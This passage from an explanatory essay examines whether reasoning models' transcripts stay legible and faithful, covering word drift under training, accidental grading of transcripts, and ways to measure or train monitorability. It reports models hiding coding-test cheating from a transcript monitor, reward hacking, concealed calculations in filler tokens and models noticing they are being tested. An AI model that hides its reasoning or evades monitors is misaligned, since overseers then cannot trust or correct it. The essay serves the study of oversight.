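| Correct after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Difference at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

The last two rows summarise how often the readers guessed correctly across all the partial transcripts. A negative number means they did worse on transcripts from reinforcement learning than on transcripts from fine-tuning. This happened with Llama and Gemma but not Qwen. Comparing versions with similar accuracy made little difference to this result.

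Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to what Qwen could already do before training. The untrained models kept going after answering a question, inventing and answering new ones, and the scoring program took the last answer it found. Qwen had often answered the real question correctly before it continued. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems.

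This fits their hypothesis, but three models is a very small sample. Qwen was also the largest, was by far the best at the task, and came from a different company with different training data. Any of these differences might explain why its transcripts stayed readable.

The published examples show what the drift looked like. One problem says that grooming a dog costs $100 and that a new customer gets 30% off. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog" was $100, took off $30, and correctly gave the cost of the grooming as $70. Calling the price of the grooming "the cost of the dog" would mislead anyone who hadn't read the question. In another problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 2 fewer, and Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The answer is right, but the numbers being subtracted are in the wrong order.

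Fine-tuning also produced nonsense. In one problem about a traffic jam, the correct number of cars that got through in the first 15 minutes is 5. The fine-tuned Gemma wrote, in the style of an ordinary worked solution, that "15 - 15 = 5 cars drove through the traffic jam". It had learned the form of such sentences by imitating human solutions, without learning to keep the arithmetic correct.

The reading test can't distinguish these faults. A reader may fail to guess the answer because a phrase has a new meaning or because the main calculation comes near the end of the transcript. After reinforcement learning, Llama's transcripts tended to restate the question at length, so the first 60% of a transcript might contain less of the calculation. The readers may also have found the fine-tuned transcripts easy because their own training included many similar solutions.

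A further test used models of the same type from the other four seeds as readers. With Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading one another's transcripts than fine-tuned models were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run had drifted in its own direction, so that even a model trained on the same problems might be unable to monitor another. But the fine-tuned models had all imitated the same solutions, which would by itself make them easy for one another to read. Showing that each run had its own language would require comparing how well a model reads its own transcripts with how well it reads those of the other runs.

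Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used only small models and one set of problems, and that the drift was far milder than in some published transcripts from leading models. They did not test the third theorem.

### Six explanations for strange wording

A reward that doesn't constrain the transcript allows the transcript to change, but doesn't explain why it changes in one way and not another. 1a3orn, the writer who examined DeepSeek V3.2's transcripts, has proposed six explanations, several of which could be true at once.

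| Explanation | How it would work |
|---|---|
| A better language | New senses and shorthand help the model solve problems or save tokens |
| Accidental habits | Useless words happen to accompany good reasoning, and training reinforces both |
| A fresh start | Filler separates the model from a line of reasoning that was going nowhere |
| Deliberate hiding | The model disguises its reasoning from the people who read it |
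| Natural drift | Nothing holds meanings in place, so they wander |
| Conflicting habits | Two habits that work well separately produce a muddle when they act together |

The most popular explanation is that the words drift towards a better language. 1a3orn found that many of DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations save no tokens, although they look like a good example of such a language because the model's developer penalised long transcripts during training. "Dog" is one token but "Dg" is two, and the same is true of "Fish" and "Fs". "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each. When 1a3orn restored the full words in a 92-token passage, it shrank to 89 tokens.

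A language the model developed to save tokens should not use more tokens than English. The abbreviations better fit 1a3orn's comparison with hurried notes, since people in a hurry abbreviate to save pen strokes or keystrokes. The model's training data presumably included many such notes, and the model used their style under pressure to be brief. Dropping verbs may still save tokens, so the penalty could have worked even though the abbreviations didn't help.

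V3.2 once wrote 到 for 道 in Chinese (both are pronounced *dào*). The model doesn't type, so it probably learned this mistake, too, from people who do. Such errors are rare, and they show where only some of the wording came from. Training may still have given other words new senses.

There is no sign that o3's words changed meaning to save space. The OpenAI study that tracked "scoreboard" and "watchers" found that, in a scenario about falsifying logs, o3 reasoned increasingly about grading and oversight as training went on, while its transcripts stayed about the same length. In alignment tests more generally, the share of transcripts in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A simpler explanation is that o3 had more to say about graders, and the reward didn't depend on which word it used for them.

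Another way to test for a private language is to paraphrase the transcript. If a model's odd wording carries information beyond its dictionary meaning, a paraphrase should lose that information and the answers should get worse. Anthropic tried this with its model Claude Mythos Preview and reported in 2026 that paraphrasing did not harm the model's performance on mathematics problems. This is good evidence against a private language in that model's mathematical reasoning, though Claude's transcripts were never among those with strange wording.

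Training could plausibly create accidental habits because it credits every token in a successful attempt, whether or not the token helped. 1a3orn compares a model to an athlete who wins while wearing red socks and then wears them to every important game. A common training method compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for attempts at the same question. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25. Leaving out a scaling step, every token in a correct attempt gets a push of +0.75 and every token in a wrong attempt gets −0.25. If "overshadow" appears once in one correct attempt and once in each of three wrong ones, the pushes cancel out. If it appears once in each of the two correct attempts and the same three wrong ones, it gets a total push of +0.75, even if it had nothing to do with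 the answers.

Chance pairings of a useless word with a correct answer should mostly cancel out over many questions. Such a word will spread more reliably if the model tends to write it after good reasoning, because it will then keep appearing in correct attempts. Meta's observation that training can reinforce gibberish in successful attempts fits this account.

The accidental words may also become slightly useful. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview gets a limited benefit from meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3" repeated in place of reasoning, because the model can do some computation while it processes each token. This also gives some support to the idea that a burst of odd words gives the model a fresh start by separating its reasoning from what came before, since both explanations depend on filler being helpful. But nobody has shown that this separation improves a model's reasoning.

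Natural drift is harder to test. If meanings drifted at random, we would expect them to change in different directions, but the four words in the OpenAI study all came to refer more often to things outside the story, such as graders. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose those words while looking for talk of grading, so they would have missed words that drifted in other directions. There is even less evidence for conflicting habits. If that explanation is right, the strangest text should appear where a problem calls for two well-practised methods at once, which an experiment could check.

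### When training does look at the transcript

Developers sometimes train the transcript directly, but this doesn't always stop the words from drifting. In o3, for example, repetitions got worse with safety training, which according to Schoen included supervised fine-tuning on transcripts. So the best-known repetitions became common after a kind of training that is supposed to limit drift, not during the training that rewarded only answers.

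This doesn't contradict the second theorem, which allows drift up to a limit and allows the examples themselves to be strange. If the example transcripts came from o3 or a similar model, fine-tuning could have reinforced the odd words they contained. That is only a guess, and nobody has published an experiment that isolates the cause. But this possibility makes the repetitions poor evidence of what outcome-based training does by itself. The changes in the meaning of "scoreboard" are better evidence, because they happened before safety training.

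DeepSeek took a different approach with R1, adding a reward to stop the model from mixing languages. The reward equaled the share of words in the transcript that were in the intended language, so a 200-word English transcript with 20 words in Chinese would score 0.9. DeepSeek reported that this slightly lowered performance, and Sullivan and Koller cite the drop as support for their third theorem.

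The loss is evidence that making a model write in one language can reduce its accuracy somewhat. It gives little evidence about whether keeping words meaningful would do the same, because the reward only counts words in the required language. "Vantage illusions parted" would get full marks as English, while a correct and clear Chinese term would lower the score. As 1a3orn points out, the loss also doesn't show that R1 had begun to invent a language, since a bilingual person who had to write rough notes in only one language might also do slightly worse.

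A more general safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's token probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tests although they had been told not to. The model's reasoning matched what it did only in the run without the penalty. Two runs can't establish a rule, but they suggest that penalising new wording may keep the old sentences in place while the model's behaviour changes, so that the reasoning reads normally but no longer matches what the model does.

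The same worry applies when a developer grades transcripts by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic both try not to reward a model for what its transcript says, since the model could then learn to write whatever scores well, but both have found that they did it anyway. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the case at OpenAI, where some of the models that graded attempts could read the transcripts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

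OpenAI found no easily measured effect of the transcripts on the grades, and a score for how useful the transcripts are for monitoring stayed about the same. Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that substantial damage is unlikely, but says a small effect could have gone undetected, because the comparison of grades could not rule out that seeing the transcript changed 1% of them. Redwood Research guesses that the whole training run covered ten trillion tokens, in which case those changed grades would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research puts the chance that the model learned to leave out signs of bad intentions at perhaps 3%.

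At Anthropic, a technical error gave reward code access to the transcripts in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. The error was confined to operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier, much smaller error with Opus 4.6, and a case with Opus 4 in which the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid the practice. A news story on Webull from August 2026 reports Anthropic's estimate that transcripts leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

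These accidents bear on whether models might hide their reasoning deliberately. 1a3orn finds deliberate hiding hard to believe as long as nothing in training depends on the transcript's content, because a model would then gain nothing by disguising its reasoning. Accidental grading breaks that condition. But a grader that penalized parts of the transcript would more probably teach a model to omit them or word them innocently than to write "marinade", so hiding would be likely to make transcripts look cleaner.

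Ordinary training of the answers may have a larger effect than any of these errors. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models put less of their reasoning into their transcripts than OpenAI's models do, mainly because Claude doesn't sharply separate the transcript from the answer. If so, training that makes the answers pleasant to read would also affect the transcripts. Mythos Preview also imitated older transcripts early in training, and through them it may have inherited habits from models that Anthropic had given some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

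## Does a model's answer depend on what its transcript says?

Suppose a model writes "12 soldiers are left over, so they need another bus" and then answers 32. The sentence may have led the model to 32, or the model may have computed 32 before writing anything. The model may also have needed the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but not that particular sentence. A word that no longer tracks what it represents can make an answer wrong only if the model uses the word to reach that answer, so how much drift harms answers depends on which explanation is right.

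Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks a model's answer depends on the meaning of its transcript. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he says "the model is reasoning like a human would". He cites as evidence the transcript of the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in 2026. But OpenAI published only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI program, so outsiders can't check how the original text relates to the proof.

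Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares transcripts to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. He suspects that models work by "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the tokens in a transcript make the model more likely to produce the right text next, and they could be English sentences, scraps of other languages or even dots. In a 2025 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, his group objects to calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking", much as McDermott objected to calling a program "UNDERSTAND".

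Between these two possibilities, an answer could depend on the transcript's tokens but not on their English meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes this distinction. The tokens must carry forward whatever the model has worked out, but they need not do so through what they mean in English. If a model regularly wrote "blue" for twelve leftover soldiers, its answer would depend on that word, but a reader couldn't tell from it that twelve soldiers were left over.

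### Transcripts from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested the question on a task where a program can check every line of a transcript. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find the shortest path through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example contained a maze, a transcript and the solution. The transcripts came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores first the squares with the lowest value of

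*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Each line of a transcript names a square and gives its *g* and *h*. If the goal is in column 4, row 3, then a square in column 1, row 2 has *h* = |1 − 4| + |2 − 3| = 4.

Models trained on correct transcripts found more solutions than models trained on solutions alone, but they often wrote an invalid transcript before giving a correct path. Further reinforcement learning produced more correct paths but did not reliably make the transcripts more valid, and in some cases made them less valid.

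Valmeekam and colleagues then trained other models on examples that paired each maze with the transcript from a different maze. A transcript might now describe a search through squares that were walls in the maze it was paired with, and give distances to a goal that was somewhere else. These models did about as well as those trained on correct transcripts, and better on an unfamiliar type of maze.

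So on this task, writing a transcript can help even if the transcript has nothing to do with the problem. This doesn't show that a model trained on meaningful transcripts ignores the meaning of the transcripts it writes. The correct paths after invalid transcripts are better evidence on that point, because they come from models trained only on correct transcripts.

In an earlier experiment, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained a small model on puzzles such as finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of ten. The model could not solve the hard versions when it had to answer immediately, but it could when it first produced a row of dots, with no words or numbers.

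Dots can help with this puzzle because its parts don't depend on one another. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 sets of three, and the network can check different sets at different dots. Dots can't carry a result forward, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed. In a long calculation where each step needs the previous result, the model has to write something that varies with the result. Pfau and his colleagues found that models learned to use dots only after special, detailed training.

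These experiments show what is possible in a network trained on one task. The maze models were not trained on natural language, and the lines of their transcripts had a meaning only in the search algorithm. A general model is trained on vast amounts of text, in which a phrase like "12 soldiers are left over" makes some continuations much more likely than others. The meaning of its words can therefore influence what it writes next, even if it is never rewarded for using them properly. All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings about reasoning, especially in smaller open models, may not apply to the newest models.

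### Ciphers, bare numbers and missing steps

If a general model's answer didn't depend on which tokens it wrote, it should reason as well in cipher as in English. Shiyuan Guo, Henry Sleight and Fabien Roger tested this in *All Code, No Thought* (2025) by prompting and fine-tuning up to ten models to work through mathematics problems in 28 ciphers. Strong models reasoned well in rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and is common on the internet. But their accuracy could fall sharply in less common ciphers, even ones they could translate accurately into English. Accuracy improved only slowly with more training on a cipher.

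This is good evidence that general models don't use their transcripts merely as filler, like a row of dots. It is weaker evidence that their answers depend on the transcript's meaning, because a sentence in cipher means the same as the original. The models seem to need the meaning in a form they have often seen before. Enciphering each word may also cause part of the loss, since it leaves the model less computation for the problem.

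Unfamiliar words interfere less with a model's understanding when the sentences around them stay intact. In 2026 the psychologist Gary Lupyan and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, replaced most or all of the content words in passages with invented ones and asked language models what the passages meant. The models often recovered the meaning, and one turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Nothing in "zawk" suggests a chair, so a model has to rely on the grammar and on what people usually write in such a context.

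A transcript full of odd words may therefore still carry content. When o3 writes that a rule "overshadows user instruction", the grammar leaves little doubt about the meaning. But Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas started with meaningful passages and kept their structure. The phrase "vantage illusions parted" has hardly any structure, and it may never have had a meaningful original. A model can also produce a fluent translation of such a phrase whether or not it meant anything.

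Some researchers change the transcript and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) did this with long multiplications and with problems that a solver completes by filling in a table step by step. For 47 × 36, a short transcript might be:

> First multiply 47 by 6, which gives 282.
> Then multiply 47 by 30, which gives 1410.
> Adding these gives 1692.

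Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the transcripts made little difference to accuracy. Altering a number partway through a transcript changed the later numbers and the answer to match. In the example, changing 282 to 292 should change the answer to 1702. The models depended on the intermediate results and hardly at all on the words around them. They could also learn to store a whole number in a single special token that no person could read. These tokens worked better than ordinary digits for multiplying five-digit numbers, but worse for the table problems, where the numbers were larger.

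That result may not hold for problems in which the words matter more. In the bus problem, "12" is useful only if the model keeps track of whether it counts soldiers or seats, whereas multiplication doesn't require keeping track of what the numbers count.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic found that how much a model's answer depends on its transcript varies widely with the type of question. They cut transcripts short, inserted mistakes and recorded how often the answer changed. Having a transcript changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of their eight sets of multiple-choice questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

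More recent reasoning models write far longer transcripts, and many of the steps seem unnecessary. A 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open models' transcripts had little effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. Cutting half the steps barely reduced accuracy.

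Deleting steps can make a transcript look less important than it is. A model that has written three times that 12 soldiers are left over will still answer 32 if someone deletes one of the three sentences, although it might get the answer wrong if all three were deleted. Deleting a passage can also exaggerate its importance if useful text is removed with it, as in Jose's removal test on illegible transcripts. Paraphrasing avoids both problems because it keeps every step and changes only the wording. But we would also expect a result like Anthropic's, in which paraphrasing did not hurt Claude Mythos Preview's performance in mathematics, if the model hardly used the transcript.

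### Easy questions and hard ones

The differences between these studies make more sense if models rely on their transcripts only for questions they can't answer without them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recalling facts, and from GPQA Diamond, which are much harder science questions.

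The researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways at successive points in each transcript. They trained a probe, a small program that predicted the choice from the model's activations, which are the numbers computed inside the network. They also stopped the model and made it answer immediately. Finally, they had another language model read the transcript so far and judge whether it had indicated an answer. This second model could reply that the text did not yet indicate one, which discouraged it from working out the answer itself.

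On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, but the reader could not identify the answer until much later. Boppana and colleagues call such transcripts "performative" because the text still looks like deliberation after the model has become confident. They measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the transcript, and the table shows the average difference between each method's rate and the reader's. A value near 0 means that the model's internal state and its text moved towards the answer at similar rates.

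| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but only moderate for GPT-OSS, whose text still lagged behind its internal state on the hard questions. The figures for GPT-OSS are also less precise because it writes fewer steps.

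A model might lean towards an answer early and still need the rest of the transcript to check it, just as a pupil who guesses 32 may do the division to make sure. Boppana and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe was confident enough and took its answer at that point. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy, which suggests that any checking in the missing text rarely changed the result.

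The study also examined passages where a transcript backtracks or announces a sudden realisation. These occurred almost only in transcripts during which the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they do seem to go with real uncertainty about the question, although Kambhampati regards a model's "aha" as a token like any other. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same step as the "aha", so a reader can't assume that the words mark when the model changed course.

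A question can be hard enough to require written reasoning from one model but not from another. Boppana and colleagues gave the easier questions to smaller versions of R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the transcript. For the full model, with 671 billion parameters, the probe was accurate almost immediately.

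Experiments with hints show the same pattern. Researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model follows it and whether its transcript reveals that it did. Dhoot reports in *Where does hint following and concealment arise* that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a model had to calculate the answer from the hint, it wrote the calculation in its transcript. Emmons and colleagues had found this earlier.

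The networks' structure helps explain this. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a way to calculate an upper limit on the number of dependent steps a network can complete without writing anything readable.

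Kambhampati finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving the solution, because that is harder than guessing the solution. He may be right about easy questions. But a model can do only a limited number of steps in one pass, so when a question needs more, the model must write something that carries its intermediate results, unless it already knows the answer or can guess it. What it writes doesn't have to be English. Special tokens that store numbers would also work.

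### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Newer models can also do more before they have to write anything down. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's transcripts with dots, and the model gained nothing from the dots. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on three kinds of artificial reasoning task, with irrelevant filler in place of reasoning. Many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points. The most effective filler varied by model.

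In a further test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to solve its main task while making its output satisfy a hidden condition involving remainders. With filler tokens, it could do this without losing accuracy on the main task, and nobody reading the filler could have discovered the second calculation. Baherwani and colleagues set the condition themselves, so the result shows that a model can pursue an unwritten aim when someone gives it one, but not that models do so on their own.

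They also tried to train the ability into an open model, Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning gave it strong preferences about which filler to write, but neither that nor supervised fine-tuning gave it a lasting benefit from filler. This may be relevant to the odd words in o3's transcripts, because training can apparently make a model favour certain meaningless tokens without making them useful.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

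*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure from 37 sets of tasks, not all of them mathematical. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, most probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because ten of the sets were too easy to show Astra's limit, with scores of at least 98%. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

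The time a problem takes a person is only a rough guide to how many steps the model performs. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on ideas that lead nowhere, while a model that recognises the right method at once may need only a short calculation. Still, the figures mean that models no longer need to write down their reasoning for a growing range of problems.

In OpenAI's study of how useful transcripts are for monitoring, Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without a transcript when their initial training has made them better at predicting ordinary text. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its transcript contains. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to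 keep this up in transcripts of tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

If a model needs its transcript less, drift in the meaning of its words will do less damage to its answers, but that drift may also happen more easily. A model that has to read its own words to solve a problem is under at least some pressure to use them consistently, and that pressure is absent on questions it can answer without them.

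### Rewarding a transcript for being informative

Developers could try to restore the connection between transcript and answer by training for it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its transcript makes its output easier to predict. The model attempts the same question *x* several times, which gives *n* transcripts *z* with their outputs *o*. The reward for an attempt is

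*r* = (1/|*o*|) · [ ln *π*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − ln( (1/*n*) Σ*ₖ* *π*(*o* | *x*, *zₖ*) ) ]

Here *π* is the probability the model gives to the output, and |*o*| is the output's length in tokens. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own transcript with how likely it is, on average, after all the transcripts for that question.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the bus problem, and one of them ends in the single token "32". If the probability of "32" is 0.9 after that attempt's transcript and 0.3 after each of the other three, the average is 0.45 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.45), or about 0.69. If the probability is the same after all four transcripts, the reward is zero.

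A model could earn this reward by inventing a code, such as writing "blue" whenever it is about to answer 32. Anwar and colleagues make this harder by limiting how far the model may change the outputs that follow a given transcript. If "blue" did not lead to 32 before training, the model can't easily learn to make it do so. The training also concentrates on the least informative transcripts, so the model gains nothing by improving transcripts that are already clear. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or evade a particular one.

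They tried the method on models whose transcripts they had first made worse. In one case, they trained GPT-OSS 120B to write shorter transcripts. Another model graded how complete and readable the transcripts were on a scale from 0 to 4, and this training lowered the average grade on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

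A harder case used a small model that cheated on programming tasks and had learned to hide the cheating from a monitor reading its transcripts. The table shows how often the monitor detected it and how often the monitor raised a false alarm.

| Training | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer transcripts | 3.9% | – |
| Reward for informative transcripts, no limit on outputs | 54.5% | 20.1% |
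| Reward for informative transcripts, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The last version also produced the most solutions that really worked. The improvement is considerable, and longer transcripts account for little of it, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of cheating attempts.

The reward has limits that follow from its formula. If a model gives the same short answer after every transcript, each transcript earns zero, whether it contains a clear argument or nonsense. Easy questions, where transcripts are most often performative, may therefore provide little training signal. A transcript can also earn a high reward if it states the answer at the end without giving reasons for it. However, Anwar and colleagues report that the training made reasoning matter more to the final answer.

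The limit on changing outputs preserves whatever meanings the words had when this training began. That is useful if they still had their ordinary meanings, but if "scoreboard" already stood for the grader, the training would make it harder for the model to go back to using the word in its usual sense.

### Translating the network's state into English

Another approach translates the model's activations into words instead of relying on the transcript. Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such method, natural language autoencoders, in 2026. It uses two adapted copies of the model. The verbalizer takes the activation at a single point in the network, which is a list of numbers, and describes it in a few short phrases. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the numbers using only these phrases. The verbalizer is rewarded during training when the reconstruction is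 close to the original.

For three Claude models, the method recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always gave the average activation. The phrases come from only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, so they leave out whatever the model encodes at other depths.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the phrases are true. The reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right activation. A librarian can likewise find a book by its shelf mark, though nobody could learn the author's argument from the mark. A phrase could similarly identify an activation while giving a false account of what that activation does in the model.

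Šekrst and Geld discuss phrases in which a model seems to believe it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers checked this by comparing tests with real use and by making test questions more realistic, and the phrases changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use. But it might be responding to an artificial style or to the typical format of a test, in which case the phrases would change in the same way without any belief about being tested.

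They prefer methods that check an explanation by intervening in the network. Another Anthropic team asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that internal features connected with Texas became active before the answer, "Austin". When the team suppressed these features and put in ones connected with California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the features had not represented the state, the swap should have failed. However, this method takes a lot of work for each question and relies on a substitute network trained to imitate the original.

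Anthropic's researchers have also used the new method to intervene on a model. While the model was writing a rhyming couplet, the phrases indicated that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the phrases, had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. This is much better evidence than a good reconstruction, because the edited word had the effect you would expect from its ordinary meaning. Šekrst and Geld reply that such an edit may work like an extra instruction in the prompt. If so, it shows that the activation influences what the model writes, but not that "plan" or "belief" is the right word for it.

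The words in these descriptions could drift as well, because the reconstruction score would be just as high if the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed a private code. To keep the phrases in normal English, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries Claude had written, then penalised it for moving away from that style. Like the KL penalties on transcripts, this keeps the wording familiar but doesn't guarantee that it accurately describes what happens inside the model.

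## Do models' words stay true to the pictures and cases they describe?

A transcript can use every word in its ordinary sense and lead directly to the model's answer, yet describe something that isn't there. The plank-cutter made this kind of mistake when he multiplied 4 by 2.5 and forgot about the offcuts. Such mistakes are easiest to study in models that take pictures or videos as input, because anyone can compare the transcript with what the model was shown.

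### How text crowds out the picture

Most models that accept images have three parts, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Perception to Reasoning*. An encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connecting module converts these to the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the text. The converted vectors work like tokens, so a picture might take up 300 places in the model's input and the question another 50. The model predicts the first token of its transcript from the picture and the question. By the 600th token, it is also using 599 tokens of its own, while the picture still takes up 300 places.

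How much the model draws on each token depends on its attention weights, which add up to 1. If the model in this example spread its attention evenly, about 83% would go to the picture after 10 tokens of transcript and 32% after 600. Real models don't spread it evenly, and could in principle keep most of it on the picture however much they wrote, so researchers have to measure how much goes there.

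*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, with the original model. The reasoning models gave less attention to the picture, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the words of the instruction. The researchers then lengthened the reasoning transcripts by adding to the model's activations the average difference between activations from long and short transcripts, and attention to the picture fell further.

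A model can pay less attention to a picture without harm. Once it has correctly written "the wall is gray", it can use that sentence instead of going back to the picture, as a person uses notes. Harm comes when the notes are wrong or leave out something that matters later, so a model's accuracy is better evidence of harm than how much attention it pays to the picture.

All eight reasoning models were also less accurate than the models they came from on five tests of perception, where the usual error is to report something the picture doesn't contain. Models trained only by reinforcement learning lost less accuracy than those that had first imitated example transcripts, though this comparison is only suggestive because the models also differed in their training data. Sullivan and Koller's theorem, by contrast, favours imitation, because imitation limits how far a model's wording can drift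 from its examples. But a model can learn to sound like someone examining a picture without learning to examine it.

As transcripts grew longer, accuracy rose and then fell, and it peaked at a shorter length on perception than on mathematics. The models did worse at both with an empty transcript. Some written reasoning may therefore help even with perception, though a model that has learned to always reason might do badly with an empty transcript just because it isn't used to one.

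To summarise this trade-off, Liu, Xu and colleagues built a test of 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. They run a model at several transcript lengths, rescale both accuracies to run from 0 to 1, and plot perception against reasoning. The score is the area under the curve. If reasoning rises from 0 to 0.6 to 1 as transcripts lengthen, while perception falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0, the area is 0.70. If perception instead drops to 0.2 at the middle length, the area is 0.40.

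Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The highest-scoring model, Ocean-R1-7B, also wrote the shortest transcripts, averaging 90 tokens on perception questions and 262 on reasoning questions. The score seems to depend more on how perception changes with length than on overall perception accuracy, since the model with the highest perception accuracy, 63.3%, scored only 0.52.

All these models came from one family, but *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (MERaLiON Team, 2026) reports a similar loss in a model for Southeast Asian languages that combines Google's Gemma 2 with an image encoder from Alibaba. After the model was trained in step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 91% to 79% for images and from 87% to 82% for videos, while it improved at mathematics. Most of the reasoning examples it trained on were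 pure text, so the training may have weakened its skill with images, regardless of how long its transcripts were.

### Valid reasoning about a hairdryer

Some of the clearest examples come from videos. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, describe a question about a person with an electric device. If the person tried to turn it on and it didn't work, what was the reason? One option is that it was already unplugged when the video began, and the other is that the person unplugged it during the video. According to a description of the video, the person picks up a red device, apparently a hairdryer, and puts it on the floor, and nothing shows that it was ever plugged in. A model's transcript went roughly like this:

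> The person plugs in the hairdryer and tries to turn it on.
> Nothing in the video shows that it worked.
> So the person may have unplugged it during the video.

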